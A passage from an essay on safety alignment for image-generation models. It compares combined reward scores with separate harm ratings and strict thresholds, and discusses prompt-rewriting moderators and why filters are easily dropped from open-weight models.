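A combined score is easier to use, because most reward-tuning methods need a single number. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* lists several preference-tuning methods with no safety feature of their own, but notes that some would work with a reward or preferences that included safety. A combined score can also reflect degrees of harm by favouring the milder of two acceptable images, whereas a fixed limit treats them alike. VisionPrefer's results suggest that even a simple average can greatly reduce NSFW content.

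But a combined score doesn't show how much weight harm was given. Changing $\lambda$ after a reward model has been trained on averaged ratings means retraining the model. Strong tuning makes the trade-off riskier because it favors images with unusually high scores, which may include harmful images appealing enough to offset the penalty for harm.

Developers should also treat disagreement about harm differently from disagreement about taste. If 70% of people prefer vivid colours, making vivid pictures by default is reasonable, and the other 30% lose little. If 30% find an image deeply degrading, the majority's indifference is a much weaker reason to produce it. Separate ratings let a developer use the average for taste and a stricter rule for harm, such as rejecting any image that more than a fifth of raters find completely harmful. Mannering and colleagues likewise had to measure attractiveness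 separately before they could correct for it.

For these reasons, it is better to collect data on harm and measure it separately from preference, even if the developer later combines the two. But a strict limit needs a reliable measure. Using Liu and colleagues' classifiers to block images would have removed about 6% of pictures from everyday captions, many of them probably harmless.

Developers can also apply the limit outside the generator. *Ethical-Lens* revises users' prompts and corrects the resulting images. VALOR, introduced in *Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation*, analyses and rewrites prompts. A company can update such a system without retraining its generator, or use different rules in different countries.

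This works well for a company that runs the generator on its own servers. But when a developer releases the weights, anyone who downloads them can leave the filters out, as Liu and colleagues point out. They argue for changing the weights themselves because this is harder to undo. The developer of an open model may therefore have to build some ethical judgement into the generator. The developer can still keep harm separate from a score for beauty by training the generator on separate safety pairs, as AlignGuard does.
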